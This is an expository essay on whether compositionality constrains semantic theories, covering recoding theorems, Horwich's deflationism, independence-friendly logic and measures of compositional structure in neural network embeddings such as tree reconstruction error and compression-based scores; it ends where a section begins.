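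The two sides agree more than the tone of their papers suggests. Lappin and Zadrozny admit that μ does not preserve sameness of meaning, and that requiring it to would make compositionality a stronger condition than the one they call vacuous. Westerståhl admits that every assignment has a compositional recoding and that compositionality is a very weak requirement, though he does not think it is empty. Both can accept that a particular m may fail to be compositional under a particular grammar, and that some compositional μ always encodes it. They differ over which of these facts matters to semantics, and the park example favours Westerståhl. Truth conditions failed to be compositional there, and this led to a better theory of pronouns, which nobody would have looked for if a table had been an acceptable answer.

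### A method or an empirical claim

According to Groenendijk and Stokhof, most formal semanticists regard compositionality as a methodological principle, a choice to do semantics in a certain way for elegance and mathematical precision. They quote Janssen, who expected that a different grammar or a more abstract notion of meaning could always handle problematic cases. He would abandon the principle only if it too often made treatments unnecessarily complicated.

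Janssen did not base this view on his theorem about replacing the grammar. Westerståhl notes that Janssen explicitly denied that the view follows from such results. Others have taken the theorem more seriously. Kracht complains that the theorem would make it worthless to call anyone's theory compositional, and he concludes that its definition of compositionality does not match what people have in mind.

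Groenendijk and Stokhof describe a view on which compositionality becomes an empirical matter once there are independent reasons to limit the grammar or the meanings. The effect of such limits is clear in formal logic, where one can prove whether a given kind of meaning is enough for compositionality. Trueman, in *Determinate Compositionality*, finds it embarrassing that first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", is obviously compositional but fails the usual definition under standard assumptions.

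The quantifiers cause the difficulty. Suppose the only objects are the numbers 2 and 4, and x stands for 2. Then "x is even" and "x is less than 3" are both true. But "every x is even" is true, while "every x is less than 3" is false. If the meaning of a formula is its truth value for the current value of x, the first two formulas are synonyms, yet swapping one for the other changes the meaning of the whole. The problem goes away if the meaning is the set of all values of x that make the formula true. These sets are {2, 4} for "x is even" and {2} for "x is less than 3", so the formulas are no longer synonyms.

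Such sets are not enough for independence-friendly logic, which the philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu developed. In this logic one can state that for every x there is a suitable y that must be chosen without knowing x. To tell whether the choice of y depended on x, one has to compare several pairs of values. Hodges published a compositional semantics for this logic in 1997, in which the meaning of a formula is a set of such collections of values. Westerståhl reports that Hodges and Peter Cameron later proved that nothing as simple as the sets for first-order logic would work, so the claim that this logic is compositional is false if meanings must be of that simpler kind.

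Westerståhl, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, regards compositionality as both methodological and empirical, like most issues in science. When a counterexample turns up, he thinks the interesting question is whether one can adjust the grammar or the meanings without losing explanatory power. Groenendijk and Stokhof are more doubtful that compositionality is empirical. If the limits on grammar and meaning are not themselves empirical, they argue, then neither is the claim that a language is compositional within those limits. They also find it hard to think of general principles about meaning that are empirical.

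There is independent evidence for grammar, at least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that moves a string of words to the front of a sentence. "The book fell, the boy believed" is acceptable English, so "the book fell" is plausibly a part of "the boy believed the book fell". The same three words occur in "the boy who put the note in the book fell", but one cannot move them to the front of that sentence. The evidence about meanings is more indirect, though judgements about who "he" can refer to were enough to cast doubt on the view that a sentence's meaning is just its truth conditions.

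Dever found that a compositional recoding does not always exist if words must keep their original meanings and only longer phrases may carry occult ones. But if even one word may carry occult meaning, compositionality no longer constrains any sentence that contains that word. A theorist who makes an exception for a single troublesome word may therefore lose the constraint on all of those sentences.

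### Horwich's deflationary account

The philosopher Paul Horwich also thinks that compositionality requires very little, but he does not recode anything. In *Deflating compositionality*, he defends the view that it places no constraint on theories of word meaning. In his account, "dogs bark" means what it does simply because it results from combining a noun with the meaning of "dogs" and a verb with the meaning of "bark". Someone who understands the words and knows how they combine thereby understands the sentence, without any further mental step.

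Horwich, in *A fresh look at compositionality*, uses the example "Mars rotates". Suppose "Mars" has its meaning because of some property U₁, and "rotates" because of some property U₂. These properties might be causal relations to objects, rules for using the words, or anything else. "Mars rotates" then has its meaning because it results from applying a word with U₂ to a word with U₁. This explanation works for any U₁ and U₂, so compositionality cannot help us choose between theories of what gives words their meanings.

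Heck objects in *Is Compositionality a Trivial Principle?* that an account like this explains nothing, because it works equally well for any division of a sentence into parts. One can start from the meaning of "dogs", or from the meanings of "dog" and the plural ending, and either way derive that "dogs bark" means that dogs bark. One can even start with the 26 letters and the space. Let "d" mean whatever "d" means, and so on, and let some function map the meanings of any string's parts to the meaning of the string. The same derivation still works, as it would if one took "catatonic" to consist of "cat", "a" and "tonic".

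Heck objects that Horwich's account asserts only that some function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole exists. If we have an independent idea of what sentences mean but none of what words mean, we can give every word a different meaning, and a suitable function is then certain to exist. The same is true if we start with the meanings of words and give every sentence a different meaning. Horwich starts with the meanings of words, so his account allows "dogs bark" to mean that Oregon is in Ohio. Van Benthem's argument has the same weakness, since it fixes the meanings of words but does not constrain those of sentences.

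A theory that specifies both can turn out to be wrong. Heck considers one in which the meaning of a predicate is the set of things it applies to and the meaning of a sentence is its truth value. If exactly the same people ate broccoli and ate cauliflower, the two predicates have the same meaning. But Jane may have eaten her broccoli passionately and her cauliflower without much interest. No function can map the same set both to the set for "ate broccoli passionately" and to the different set for "ate cauliflower passionately", so the theory cannot treat adverbs as operating on predicates.

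This argument refutes the claim that Horwich has explained how words determine the meanings of sentences. It does not show that a sentence's meaning depends on anything beyond its words and their arrangement, and Heck does not say that it does. But even if meaning depends on nothing else, that is not obvious. Szabo (2008) observes that someone who accepts "Some bachelors are married" is arguably confused about the words, whereas someone who accepts "Some natural languages are not compositional" shows no such confusion.

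Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, attack Horwich's account of understanding. They compare understanding a sentence to knowing your bank balance. If you started with three dollars, deposited two and withdrew one, your balance is four dollars. You may know all three facts and still not know the balance, because you have not done the sum. Similarly, the words of a sentence and their arrangement may determine its meaning even if we have not worked it out. Their example is "Dogs dogs dogs dog dog dogs", where "dog" is sometimes a verb. A reader given all the word meanings and a diagram of the grammar may still not understand it.

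Fodor and Lepore report Horwich's reply that knowledge of a language, unlike knowledge of a bank balance, is implicit, and that implicit beliefs need no inference. They answer that he is confusing beliefs we are unaware of with beliefs we are merely disposed to form. An English speaker can in some sense understand endless sentences that nobody has uttered, and they concede that this ability may require only the words and the grammar. But actually understanding a sentence on a particular occasion is an event, and it may well involve inference, even if unconscious. This seems right, and it matters for the usual argument for compositionality, which is about how people understand new sentences when they hear them.

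Fodor and Lepore accept that compositionality is, strictly speaking, neutral on the meanings of words, but they maintain that it becomes a severe test when combined with other requirements on semantic theories. Suppose the meaning of a word is a stereotype. A typical pet might be a dog and a typical fish a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which one could hardly work out from the other two. Horwich replies that this reasoning rests on a false "uniformity assumption", that if word meanings come from a certain kind of property, phrase meanings must come from the same kind. He can say that "pet" and "fish" get their meanings from stereotypes, while "pet fish" gets its meaning from how it combines the two words. The argument against the stereotype theory therefore relies on the uniformity assumption as well as compositionality, and the theory survives if that assumption is false.

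### Systematic meanings without compositionality

Lappin and Zadrozny have another reason not to worry if compositionality is vacuous. They think semantics can do without it, and that semanticists have mistaken it for something more general, a systematic connection between the meaning of an expression and the meanings of its parts. The philosopher Donald Davidson, for example, argued that people could not learn a language unless the meaning of each sentence depended on a finite number of its features. Lappin and Zadrozny agree that meanings must be systematic, but they don't think the rules need to give each expression exactly one meaning.

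"Most critics reviewed two films" can mean that most critics reviewed two films each, possibly different ones, or that there are two particular films that most critics reviewed. A function returns only one output for the same inputs, so theorists in Montague's tradition give the sentence two derivations, one for each reading. Pelletier, whose views Westerståhl discusses, considers such sentences a real problem for compositionality because they have no ambiguous words and only one grammatical structure.

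Lappin and Zadrozny propose replacing the function with a relation R between the meanings of the parts and the possible readings of the whole. The meaning of the sentence is the set of these readings, and context helps listeners choose one. As an early example, they cite Robin Cooper's 1983 book, which uses quantifier storage. This technique sets aside phrases like "two films" and brings them back at different stages of interpretation, so a single grammatical structure can yield several readings. Later theories of underspecified meaning extend the idea to other kinds of ambiguity.

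Whether this is really an alternative to compositionality depends on R. Suppose R is the same for all expressions that a given grammatical operation builds from two parts. If the meanings of the parts are x and y, the set of readings of the whole is

G(x, y) = {z : R relates x and y to z}.

G is an ordinary composition function, so the assignment of sets is compositional after all. If R may vary between expressions, the assignment can fail the substitution test, but then it is unclear why we should call it systematic.

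Westerståhl prefers to extend the definition of compositionality. He keeps the individual readings as meanings and allows one grammatical operation to have several composition functions. For the sentence about critics, one function gives the reading with two films for each critic, and another gives the reading with the same two films for most of them. Listeners can work out both readings from the same parts. He still calls this compositional, provided the functions are specified in advance and depend only on the grammatical operation.

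Relations are as easy to construct as functions, since one can fill a table with several arbitrary readings per entry instead of one. Davidson's language learner needs rules that carry over from familiar sentences to new ones, and an arbitrary table does not provide them, however many readings it lists.

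## Restrictions that give compositionality content

The definition of compositionality allows arbitrary tables, so excluding them requires a further restriction. One can limit the composition functions, limit what kinds of objects can be meanings, or penalize longer descriptions. Each restriction rules out some assignments of meaning, but whoever adopts one has to justify the choice.

### Limiting the composition function

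Zadrozny suggests calling a compositional semantics systematic if its functions belong to some chosen class. The computable functions are too large a class, since they include his own tables. He therefore tries polynomials, which one builds from variables and natural numbers by adding and multiplying.

His test case is a pair of grammars for decimal numerals. The grammar ND writes a new digit D after a numeral N, so the value of the whole is 10 × N + D, which is a polynomial. The grammar DN writes the digit in front, as in Janssen's example of numerals with leading zeros. The value is then

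D × 10^length(N) + N,

where the exponent depends on how many digits N has.

Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of D and N always gives the value of DN, the numeral formed by putting the digit D before the numeral N. If D is 1, the polynomial must turn N into N + 10 when N has one digit, into N + 100 when it has two, and so on. Two polynomials in one variable are identical if they agree at more points than the degree of either. For some length k, there are more k-digit numerals than the degree of the proposed polynomial. The polynomial must therefore equal N + 10^k everywhere, which is wrong for numerals of any other length.

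The failure depends on both the grammar and the usual values. If we give up those values, DN also has a polynomial semantics, 10 × N + D. As Zadrozny notes, this amounts to reading numerals backwards, so "27" would mean seventy-two.

A finite list of examples may not reveal the failure, because if we use only the digits 1 to 9, some polynomial of high enough degree gives the right values for any finite list of numerals. Zadrozny therefore recommends a tighter restriction, to polynomials of degree 1, so that three examples are enough. For ND, the values of "11", "12" and "21" leave 10 × N + D as the only candidate. For DN, the values of "11" and "12" imply that writing 1 in front of a numeral adds 10 to its value, so "111" would have to mean twenty-one instead of one hundred and eleven.

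The digit 0 causes a more basic problem, which Zadrozny's paper does not discuss. His grammars allow leading zeros, so DN fails the substitution test just as Janssen's numerals did, because "7" and "07" have the same value but "17" and "107" do not. DN therefore has no composition function on values. The restriction to polynomials matters only if we leave out the digit 0. The value of a numeral then determines its length, so D × 10^length(N) + N is a composition function, and Zadrozny's proof still shows that it is not a polynomial.

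One can also repair DN, zeros included, by giving numerals richer meanings. The following derivation is again not Zadrozny's. Let the meaning of a numeral be the pair (v, p), where v is its value and p is 10 to the power of its length. "7" then means (7, 10) and "07" means (7, 100). Writing a digit d in front of a numeral with the meaning (v, p) gives

(d × p + v, 10 × p).

With d = 1, the two numerals become (17, 100) and (107, 1000), as they should. Both members of the new pair are polynomials in d, v and p. So the grammar has a systematic semantics if meanings are pairs of numbers, but not if they are single numbers.

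A numeral's value and length together determine its digits, so no two numerals have the same pair. Westerståhl's pairing of each expression with its old meaning also leaves no synonyms, so we can't distinguish it from this repair by asking which numerals are synonyms. No compositional recoding could have preserved any synonyms here, because numerals with the same value but different lengths have different values once a 1 is put in front of them.

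The composition functions, however, are very different. Westerståhl's function ignores the values of the parts and looks up the value of the whole numeral. The rule for (v, p) calculates the new value from the old ones, so someone who learned it from three-digit numerals can apply it to thirty-digit numerals. If the digits 3 and 8 traded values, the value of every longer numeral containing either digit would change accordingly under this rule.

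Addition and multiplication are an obvious choice for numerals, but someone could reasonably add an operation that returns 10 to the power of a number's length, and then DN without zeros would be systematic. Outside arithmetic it is harder to say which operations are basic. Zadrozny's other example concerns the formula "a or (b and c)", to which his tables can give the normal meaning of "(a or b) and c". He shows that this is impossible if composition has to be a Boolean polynomial. Suppose a is true and b is false. Then "b and c" is false whatever c is, so the two values being combined never change, but the desired output has the same truth value as c. Every function from truth values to truth values is a Boolean polynomial, so the restriction excludes his tables only because their meanings are not truth values.

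### Limiting the kind of meaning

Independence-friendly logic shows the effect of limiting meanings directly. In the ordinary first-order sentence "for every x there is a y", the choice of y may depend on x. In 1961 the logician Leon Henkin introduced sentences that combine more than one such pair, for example "for every x there is a y" and "for every z there is a w", where y depends only on x and w only on z. First-order logic cannot express all such sentences. Hintikka and Sandu's notation can, because (∃y/x) means "there is a y that one can choose without knowing x".

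Truth in this logic depends on a game, which Mann (2007), in *Independence-friendly cylindric set algebras*, describes. Eloïse tries to verify the sentence and Abélard tries to falsify it. He chooses the objects for "every" and she chooses those for "there is". The sentence is true if Eloïse has a strategy that always wins, and false if Abélard has one. Consider

∀x (∃y/x) x = y.

Abélard picks an object, and Eloïse has to pick the same one without seeing his choice. If there are at least two objects, neither player can be sure of winning, because Eloïse may guess correctly or incorrectly, so the sentence is neither true nor false. If we replace "x = y" with "y ≤ x", the sentence is true of the natural numbers, because Eloïse can always choose 0.

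Small changes to a sentence can matter a great deal. *The dynamics of imperfect information* (Galliani, 2012) discusses ∀x ∃z (∃y/x) x = y, which is always true because Eloïse can see x when she chooses z, so she copies x into z and then z into y.

In first-order logic, the meaning of a formula can be the set of values that make it true. Suppose the only objects are 2 and 4, and take the formula (∃y/x) x = y by itself. Eloïse can win by choosing 2 if x is 2 and 4 if x is 4, so the formula has the same set of values, {2, 4}, as x = x. But ∀x x = x is true and ∀x (∃y/x) x = y is not, so using these sets as meanings fails the substitution test.

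Hodges solved the problem by asking for which sets of values Eloïse has a single winning strategy. Logicians now call a set of this kind a team, and the meaning of a formula is the collection of its winning teams. In *Logics of imperfect information*, Hodges explains why the meaning has to be a set of sets. A player who can see the opponent's move can prepare a strategy for each possible move and use the one that applies, but a player who can't see it needs one strategy that works for all of them. Before he found this solution, Hodges had almost convinced himself that he would need sets of sets of sets, and so on.

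With the two objects 2 and 4, there are five possible meanings for a formula about x:

| Formula | Winning teams |
|---|---|
| x ≠ x | the empty team |
| x = 2 | the empty team, {2} |
| x = 4 | the empty team, {4} |
| (∃y/x) x = y | the empty team, {2}, {4} |
| x = x | the empty team, {2}, {4}, {2, 4} |

For any two of these formulas, some longer sentence is true when it contains one but not when it contains the other. For example, "there is an x such that x = 4 and …" is true if we complete it with (∃y/x) x = y, but not if we complete it with x = 2. A compositional semantics that correctly determines which sentences are true must therefore give the five formulas five different meanings. A set of two objects has only four subsets, so subsets cannot supply all five meanings.

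This is a small case of the counting proof in Cameron and Hodges (2001), *Some combinatorics of imperfect information*. If Eloïse's strategy works for a team, it also works for every subset of that team, so a meaning is a collection of teams that includes all subsets of its members. Mann (2008) shows in *"Iff" is not expressible in independence-friendly logic* how to write a formula for any such collection. The method describes each of the largest teams with a formula, joins the formulas with "or", and makes Eloïse choose between them without knowing x. She then has a winning strategy only if a single formula covers every value x might have.

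The number of such collections soon exceeds the number of subsets:

| Objects | Subsets | Possible meanings of a formula about x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 167 |
| 5 | 32 | 7,580 |
| 6 | 64 | 7,828,353 |

Cameron and Hodges's last number is so large because six objects have 20 subsets with three members. Each selection of these, together with all their smaller subsets, is a separate meaning, so there are at least 2^20 meanings, or more than a million.

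There would be enough sets of pairs for the meanings with six objects, but not with eight, where there are 2^64 sets of pairs and at least 2^70 meanings. Galliani explains that sets of triples, or of any longer sequences, also become too few as the number of objects grows.

*Compositionality is not the problem* (Hodges 1998) argues that the principle of compositionality concerns only when two expressions have the same meaning, not what that meaning is. We can therefore use the principle to count how many meanings a language needs, and reject a proposed kind of meaning if there are too few of that kind.

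The result partly vindicates Hintikka, who had written that there was no realistic hope of compositional truth conditions for this logic but admitted that he had no proof. His claim is true if meanings have to be sets of objects or of finite sequences of objects, but not if they can be anything, because Hodges's semantics is compositional. The logician Jon Barwise had offered a proof of a similar claim about Henkin's sentences. According to Hodges, that proof shows only that one cannot state the rules in first-order logic, which he finds unsurprising.

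Even then, the proof does not cover infinite structures. These have more than enough subsets to give each group of interchangeable formulas its own, and the resulting semantics is compositional even though the subsets are only labels. Cameron and Hodges thought it was common sense that no sensible semantics of this kind exists, but they knew of no theorem that proved it.

Galliani later supplied one by requiring that if two structures differ only in which objects occupy which positions, a formula's meanings in them must differ in the same way. In a structure with infinitely many objects and no relations except identity, exchanging two objects leaves the structure unchanged, so it must also leave each formula's meaning unchanged. The only subsets that never change under such exchanges are the empty set and the set of all objects, but x ≠ x, x = x and (∃y/x) x = y need three different meanings.

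The preference for sets of objects or sequences comes from Alfred Tarski's semantics for first-order logic, and someone designing a new logic need not keep it. Galliani's condition is easier to defend because it only prevents meanings from depending on arbitrary labels, and because the standard semantics for first-order logic and modal logic meet it, as does Hodges's. Researchers need similar grounds for limiting alignment maps, the functions they use to re-describe a network's activations as the variables of a proposed algorithm.

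### Charging for description length

Zadrozny himself gave up on polynomials, because being a polynomial is not an intrinsic property of a meaning function. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* (2000), he instead proposes looking for the simplest compositional semantics. He uses the statistician Jorma Rissanen's principle that the best theory of some data minimises the length of the theory plus the length of the data when encoded using the theory. Under Zadrozny's new definition, a compositional meaning function counts as a compositional semantics for a set of expressions only if it has the shortest encoding and no other such function covers more of the expressions.

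He tries this on an artificial corpus with 10 verbs and 100 nouns, which form 1,000 two-word sentences. Each sentence is paired with a meaning made up of an action and an object. The action is the verb and the object is the noun, except in "kick bucket", which has the action "die" and no object.

Each entry takes 18 symbols, so the full list of 1,000 entries takes 18,000. A table that makes the corpus compositional, with an entry for every combination of a verb's meaning and a noun's meaning, takes about 30,000 symbols. Zadrozny's earlier theorem produces tables of this sort, which are worse descriptions of the corpus than the full list when judged by length.

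To find a shorter description, he adapts an algorithm that merges words into classes and always picks the merger that saves the most. Each verb occurs in 100 entries and each noun in only 10. Merging two ordinary verbs therefore saves about 1,800 symbols and merging two nouns about 170, so the algorithm starts with the verbs. (Zadrozny's figures for the savings are higher, because he counts the entries that remain after a merger as a single entry, but the order is the same.) "Kick" stays out at first because it differs from the other verbs in one combination. When the algorithm has also merged the nouns, four rules remain:

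| Verb | Noun | Action | Object | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any except "kick" | any except "bucket" | the verb | the noun | 891 |
| any except "kick" | "bucket" | the verb | bucket | 9 |
| "kick" | any except "bucket" | kick | the noun | 99 |
| "kick" | "bucket" | die | none | 1 |

The rules take 72 symbols and the lists of verbs and nouns take another 222, for a total of 294. The first rule is the compositional semantics a linguist would write for the corpus, and the last rule covers the idiom.

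The second rule is still redundant, because "bucket" can be grouped with the other nouns in the first. Only "kick" then needs special treatment. Zadrozny adopts this version and concludes that it gives a formal basis for calling "kick", rather than "bucket", the idiomatic word.

His own measures do not support this conclusion. One could equally treat "bucket" as special and let "kick" join the other verbs. Both grammars have 283 symbols by his count. The main rule covers 900 sentences if "kick" is special but 990 if "bucket" is, so the requirement to cover as much as possible favours treating "bucket" as special. If we instead say that one function covers more than another only when it covers everything the other does and something else, neither main rule covers more than the other, and the definition permits both grammars.

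The definition is also unclear about how to weigh length against coverage. This matters because a meaning function that covers nothing has the shortest encoding. Rissanen's principle avoids this problem by counting the length of the encoding for the whole corpus, including sentences that no general rule covers. By this measure, the two grammars are tied. This seems right, because "kick" and "bucket" behave unusually only when combined with each other.

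Zadrozny also mentions a shorter grammar, of 262 symbols, that has one rule for all verbs and nouns and a separate rule for the idiom. It overgeneralises, because it also gives "kick bucket" its literal meaning, which is not in the corpus. The English phrase does have that literal meaning, however, so the shortest grammar is arguably the most accurate description of it.

The choice of notation matters less here than the choice of operations did for the numerals. Zadrozny points out that the shortest possible length does not depend on the language of description. More exactly, the shortest lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translation program. Changing the notation therefore won't make a table competitive for a large corpus, but it could easily reverse the difference between 294 and 283 symbols, so small savings don't mean much. No algorithm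 can find the shortest description in general, so in practice people compare the descriptions they have found. Both limitations also apply to complexity measures for neural representations.

### The cost of working out a meaning

A composition function with a short description can be slow to compute. For the numerals of DN, Westerståhl's function simply joins the strings and reads off the value of the result. But it rereads the whole numeral each time a digit is added, so building a 20-digit numeral takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 digit readings, while the rule for (v, p) handles each of the 20 digits once.

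The philosopher Peter Pagin wants to justify compositionality by complexity of this kind. The usual justification is that people can work out the meanings of expressions they have never heard. Pagin objects in *Interpretational Complexity* that meanings may be computable without being compositional. For example, schoolchildren can work out the value of "107", although the values of numerals are not compositional under the grammar DN.

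In *Compositionality II*, Pagin and Westerståhl observe that hearers interpret sentences more or less as they hear them, so there must be a limit on the work involved. The definition of compositionality allows composition functions that are slow or even uncomputable. Requiring computability would still allow slow ones, so it doesn't explain how conversation is possible. They therefore consider a stronger requirement, that composition functions be polynomials over meanings, where a polynomial is a fixed combination of basic operations, which need not be arithmetical. A hearer can then interpret each word and each grammatical operation directly, without intermediate steps. Pagin and Westerståhl note that all standard examples of compositional semantics satisfy this requirement.

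The limited time that hearers have is thus a better reason for Zadrozny's restriction. If the grammar is unrestricted and the semantics is recursive but not compositional, the number of steps needed to interpret a sentence can grow factorially with its length, so that an eleventh word multiplies the work by eleven. Which operations count as basic still depends on what a brain can do in one step, and we cannot learn that by counting operations on paper.

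Pagin and Westerståhl conclude only that there is reason to think compositionality desirable, which does not explain how a language could become compositional. Pagin (2013) discusses a similar gap in the explanation that compositional languages require less semantic knowledge and can express more. Even if these advantages are real, a language presumably did not jump from being unsystematic to being compositional, so one has to explain how it could have got there step by step. Easier processing might be part of the explanation, since one compositional construction makes its own sentences easier to interpret even if the rest of the language stays irregular. Whether languages actually developed in this way is a historical question, and we cannot answer it from the complexity of the rules.

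## Measuring compositional structure in learned vectors

A linguist who asks whether English is compositional starts with a grammar that divides sentences into parts, but a network provides only a list of vectors. The vector for "black cat" does not mark off the contribution of "black". In a language model, the vector at "cat" also depends on the words before it, so no single vector can serve as the meaning of "cat". Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, treats compositionality as relative to a chosen set of rules for building wholes from parts. On this view, whether a network is compositional is a complete question only once the rules are specified.

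### Different inputs get different vectors

A network can fail the substitution test only if two inputs have the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard language model almost certainly has no such pair. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's parameters. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the distance is either zero for all parameters or nonzero with probability one when the parameters are chosen at random. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by describing, for each pair of prompts, parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. They also prove that the result still holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

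The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector in any model or layer. They counted vectors less than 0.000001 apart as a collision, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from internal vectors to the probabilities that a model outputs.

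A language model's vectors are therefore compositional for the same uninteresting reason as Westerståhl's pairs of expressions and meanings. The composition function recovers the two inputs from their vectors, joins them and runs the network on the result. This function would exist however the vectors were arranged. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm for recovering the inputs, although it needs the vectors at every position of the prompt, not just the last. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error.

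### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, assumes that we already know how each input divides into parts, and measures how well the vectors reflect that division. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a composition function, such as addition, and a way to measure the distance between vectors.
2. Give each basic part an adjustable vector, and build a vector for each whole by applying the composition function to the vectors of its parts.
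3. Adjust the vectors of the parts until the built vectors are as close as possible to the network's own.

The tree reconstruction error (TRE) is the average distance that remains after fitting. The procedure fits the vectors of the parts, so it does not need to find them in the network.

Suppose a network represents four phrases with two numbers each, and the composition function is addition. If "hot" is (2, 0), "cold" is (0, 2), "soup" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), the second column below gives the sums. A network whose phrase vectors equal these sums has a TRE of zero. Now suppose that "hot dog", which names a sausage, has the vector (2, 5) instead.

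| Phrase | Sum of the original parts | Network's vector | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot soup | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| hot dog | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | (2, 4) |
| cold soup | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| cold dog | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 4) |

The last column uses a fit that minimises the squared distances, for example with "hot" as (2, 0), "cold" as (0, 0), "soup" as (1, 1) and "dog" as (0, 4). Every phrase is now off by 1, so the TRE is 1 and the errors don't show that "hot dog" is the exception. Zadrozny's corpus had a similar problem with "kick" and "bucket". In this example, more data would help. With ten adjectives, ten nouns and the same single exception, "hot dog" would be off by 3.24 and no other phrase by more than 0.36.

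The error disappears if we allow any composition function. We can keep the original parts and use a function that returns (2, 5) for the vectors of "hot" and "dog", and the sum for all other pairs. Andreas observes that some function always achieves zero error if no two inputs have the same division into parts. Strictly, this also requires that two parts with the same vector never behave differently inside a larger input. This is the substitution test, which language models pass anyway. Andreas concludes that we essentially have to commit to a restricted composition function in advance. A low TRE with addition therefore means that the vectors are nearly sums, which is a much stronger property than compositionality.

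Additivity can also be the wrong claim to test, because addition ignores order, as Buridan's sums did. For messages where order matters, Andreas multiplies the vectors for the two parts by different fitted matrices before adding them.

Additive TRE captures something that people recognise as compositionality. Andreas trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text, then compared each phrase's error with human ratings of how literal the phrase is. Phrases that people rated as more literal tended to have lower errors (correlation −0.34). The phrases with the lowest errors included "application form" and "polo shirt", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg".

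However, a network can also get a low error by representing very little. If it gives every two-word phrase the same vector, each word can be assigned half of that vector, and the halves add up to a perfect fit. In a game in which one network described objects to another, lower errors went with lower rewards across 100 pairs of networks (r = 0.57), largely because some speakers sent the same message regardless of the object.

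### Additive fits to language models

Researchers have since applied such tests to larger models. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses parse trees to divide each phrase into two parts, then fits a function that predicts the phrase's vector from the vectors of those parts. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, compared six kinds of composition function, including addition and multiplication, on compound words. A linear function fitted by ridge regression performed best. It worked well for most of the embedding models they tested, from Mistral, OpenAI and Google, but much less well for BERT, an older model.

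Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether adding vectors for the parts predicts the vectors of combinations left out of the fit. They used 2,458 sentences labelled with the kinds of information they contain, such as a location or a film genre. The sentences had 90 combinations of 47 labels, and Guo and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each combination. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each label to the other 89 averages, and added the label vectors to predict the missing average. As a baseline, they repeated the test with shuffled labels.

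| Model | Cosine similarity | Cosine, shuffled | True vector among five nearest | Five nearest, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Llama 2 has the highest similarity but the lowest success rate in finding the right vector, because all its vectors point in similar directions. The problem is even clearer in an untrained BERT, where the similarity is 0.988 whether or not the labels are shuffled. The informative comparison is therefore with shuffled labels, and in all three models in the table the additive fit is clearly better with the real labels. Because the test uses averages, it does not measure how close individual sentences are to the sums.

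The baseline also changes the conclusion about layers. Relative to the baseline, SBERT's last layer, layer 6, is the most additive, whereas Guo and colleagues report that additive structure increases through the layers, peaks at layer 4 or 5 and drops at layer 6. Similarity does fall from 0.94 to 0.78 between layers 5 and 6, but with shuffled labels it falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49.

### Compositionality as compression

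Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, want a definition of compositionality that does not take the parts as given or fix the form of the composition function, so they use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y.

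Let Z be a table of a network's vectors for many inputs. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector and then translates the sentences into vectors. The sentences, W, need not be in any human language. The length of the program has four components:

- K(p_w) is the complexity of the language, i.e. of the probability distribution p_w over possible sentences.
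- K(W|p_w) is the number of bits needed to write the sentences in that language, where likelier sentences take fewer bits.
- K(f) is the complexity of the function f that translates sentences into vectors, which Elmoznino and colleagues call the semantics.
- K(Z|W, f) is the number of bits needed to correct the errors that f makes.

The four add up to K(Z), and the program chooses the language, the sentences and f together to make this sum as small as possible. The compositionality of the representation is then

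C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / (K(f) + K(Z|W, f)).

The ratio is high if the vectors contain much information but a short f can produce them accurately from sentences. A network that gives every input the same vector no longer gets a perfect score, because K(Z) is tiny. Like Zadrozny's definition based on description length, this measure penalizes arbitrary tables, but it applies to vectors and measures how compositional they are.

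If the sentences are already given, for example as English text, Elmoznino and colleagues hold them fixed and write the measure as C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L), where W^L is the given sentences. Its lowest value, 1, means that knowing the sentences does not help compress the vectors.

Suppose sentences have 16 words from a vocabulary of 10, and vectors have 64 numbers. If each word contributes four numbers of its own, f needs a table of only 10 × 4 = 40 numbers. If words have meanings only in pairs, like idioms, the table needs eight numbers for each of the 100 possible pairs, or 800 in total. Groups of four words need 160,000 numbers. If each whole sentence is an idiom, the table has 10^16 entries. K(f) grows with the table, and the score falls towards 1.

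One can also count the possible codes. If there are 64 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, and 64 two-symbol names, there are 64! ways to match names to objects, so specifying an arbitrary matching takes about 296 bits. If one symbol always stands for the colour and the other for the shape, about 32 bits are enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a general argument that the bounds on complexity are much lower for compositional codes than for typical arbitrary ones.

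### Experiments with the compression measure

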